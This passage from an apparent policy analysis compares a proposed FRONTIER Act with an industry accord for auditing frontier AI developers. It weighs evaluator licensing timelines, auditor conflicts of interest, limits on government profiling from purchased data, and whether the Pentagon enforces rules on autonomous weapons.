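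Some evidence supports this worry. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research twice in less than five months, so a statute containing the original definition would soon have been out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for evaluators. Once a suitable evaluator was licensed, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. The first assessment might therefore not start until about 18 months after the bill became law, whereas the accord could produce audits much sooner.

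However, the worry applies mainly to tests of what models can do. A rule against profiling citizens from purchased data would not need updating with each better model. Congress could pass such a rule without deciding how to measure bioweapons risk or what counts as automated research.

Licensing would probably help keep auditors independent, but it would not be enough. METR has contradicted Anthropic in public without a government licence, but it is unusual because donors pay for its work. Companies that have to hire an auditor will mostly find firms that need the fees, and Bullock's prediction about those firms is plausible. The Gujarat experiment points to other safeguards, including random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and repeated measurements. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among licensed evaluators, so part of the conflict of interest would remain.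 But it would let the government order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which is similar to the repeated measurements in Gujarat. The accord provides for none of these safeguards.

The hardest disagreement is over whether a government will enforce limits on itself. The federal exemptions and Congress's failure to restrict purchases of personal data suggest that legislators are reluctant to limit the government. Tillipman still thinks these questions belong to Congress and the courts, because contracts leave the executive branch to interpret its own limits. Limits set by vendors are a partial substitute, but the Pentagon has shown that it can exclude a vendor that insists on them.

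Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office show that a statute does not guarantee enforcement either. But only Congress can repeal the requirement that the office submit its report before full production, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons without asking Congress.
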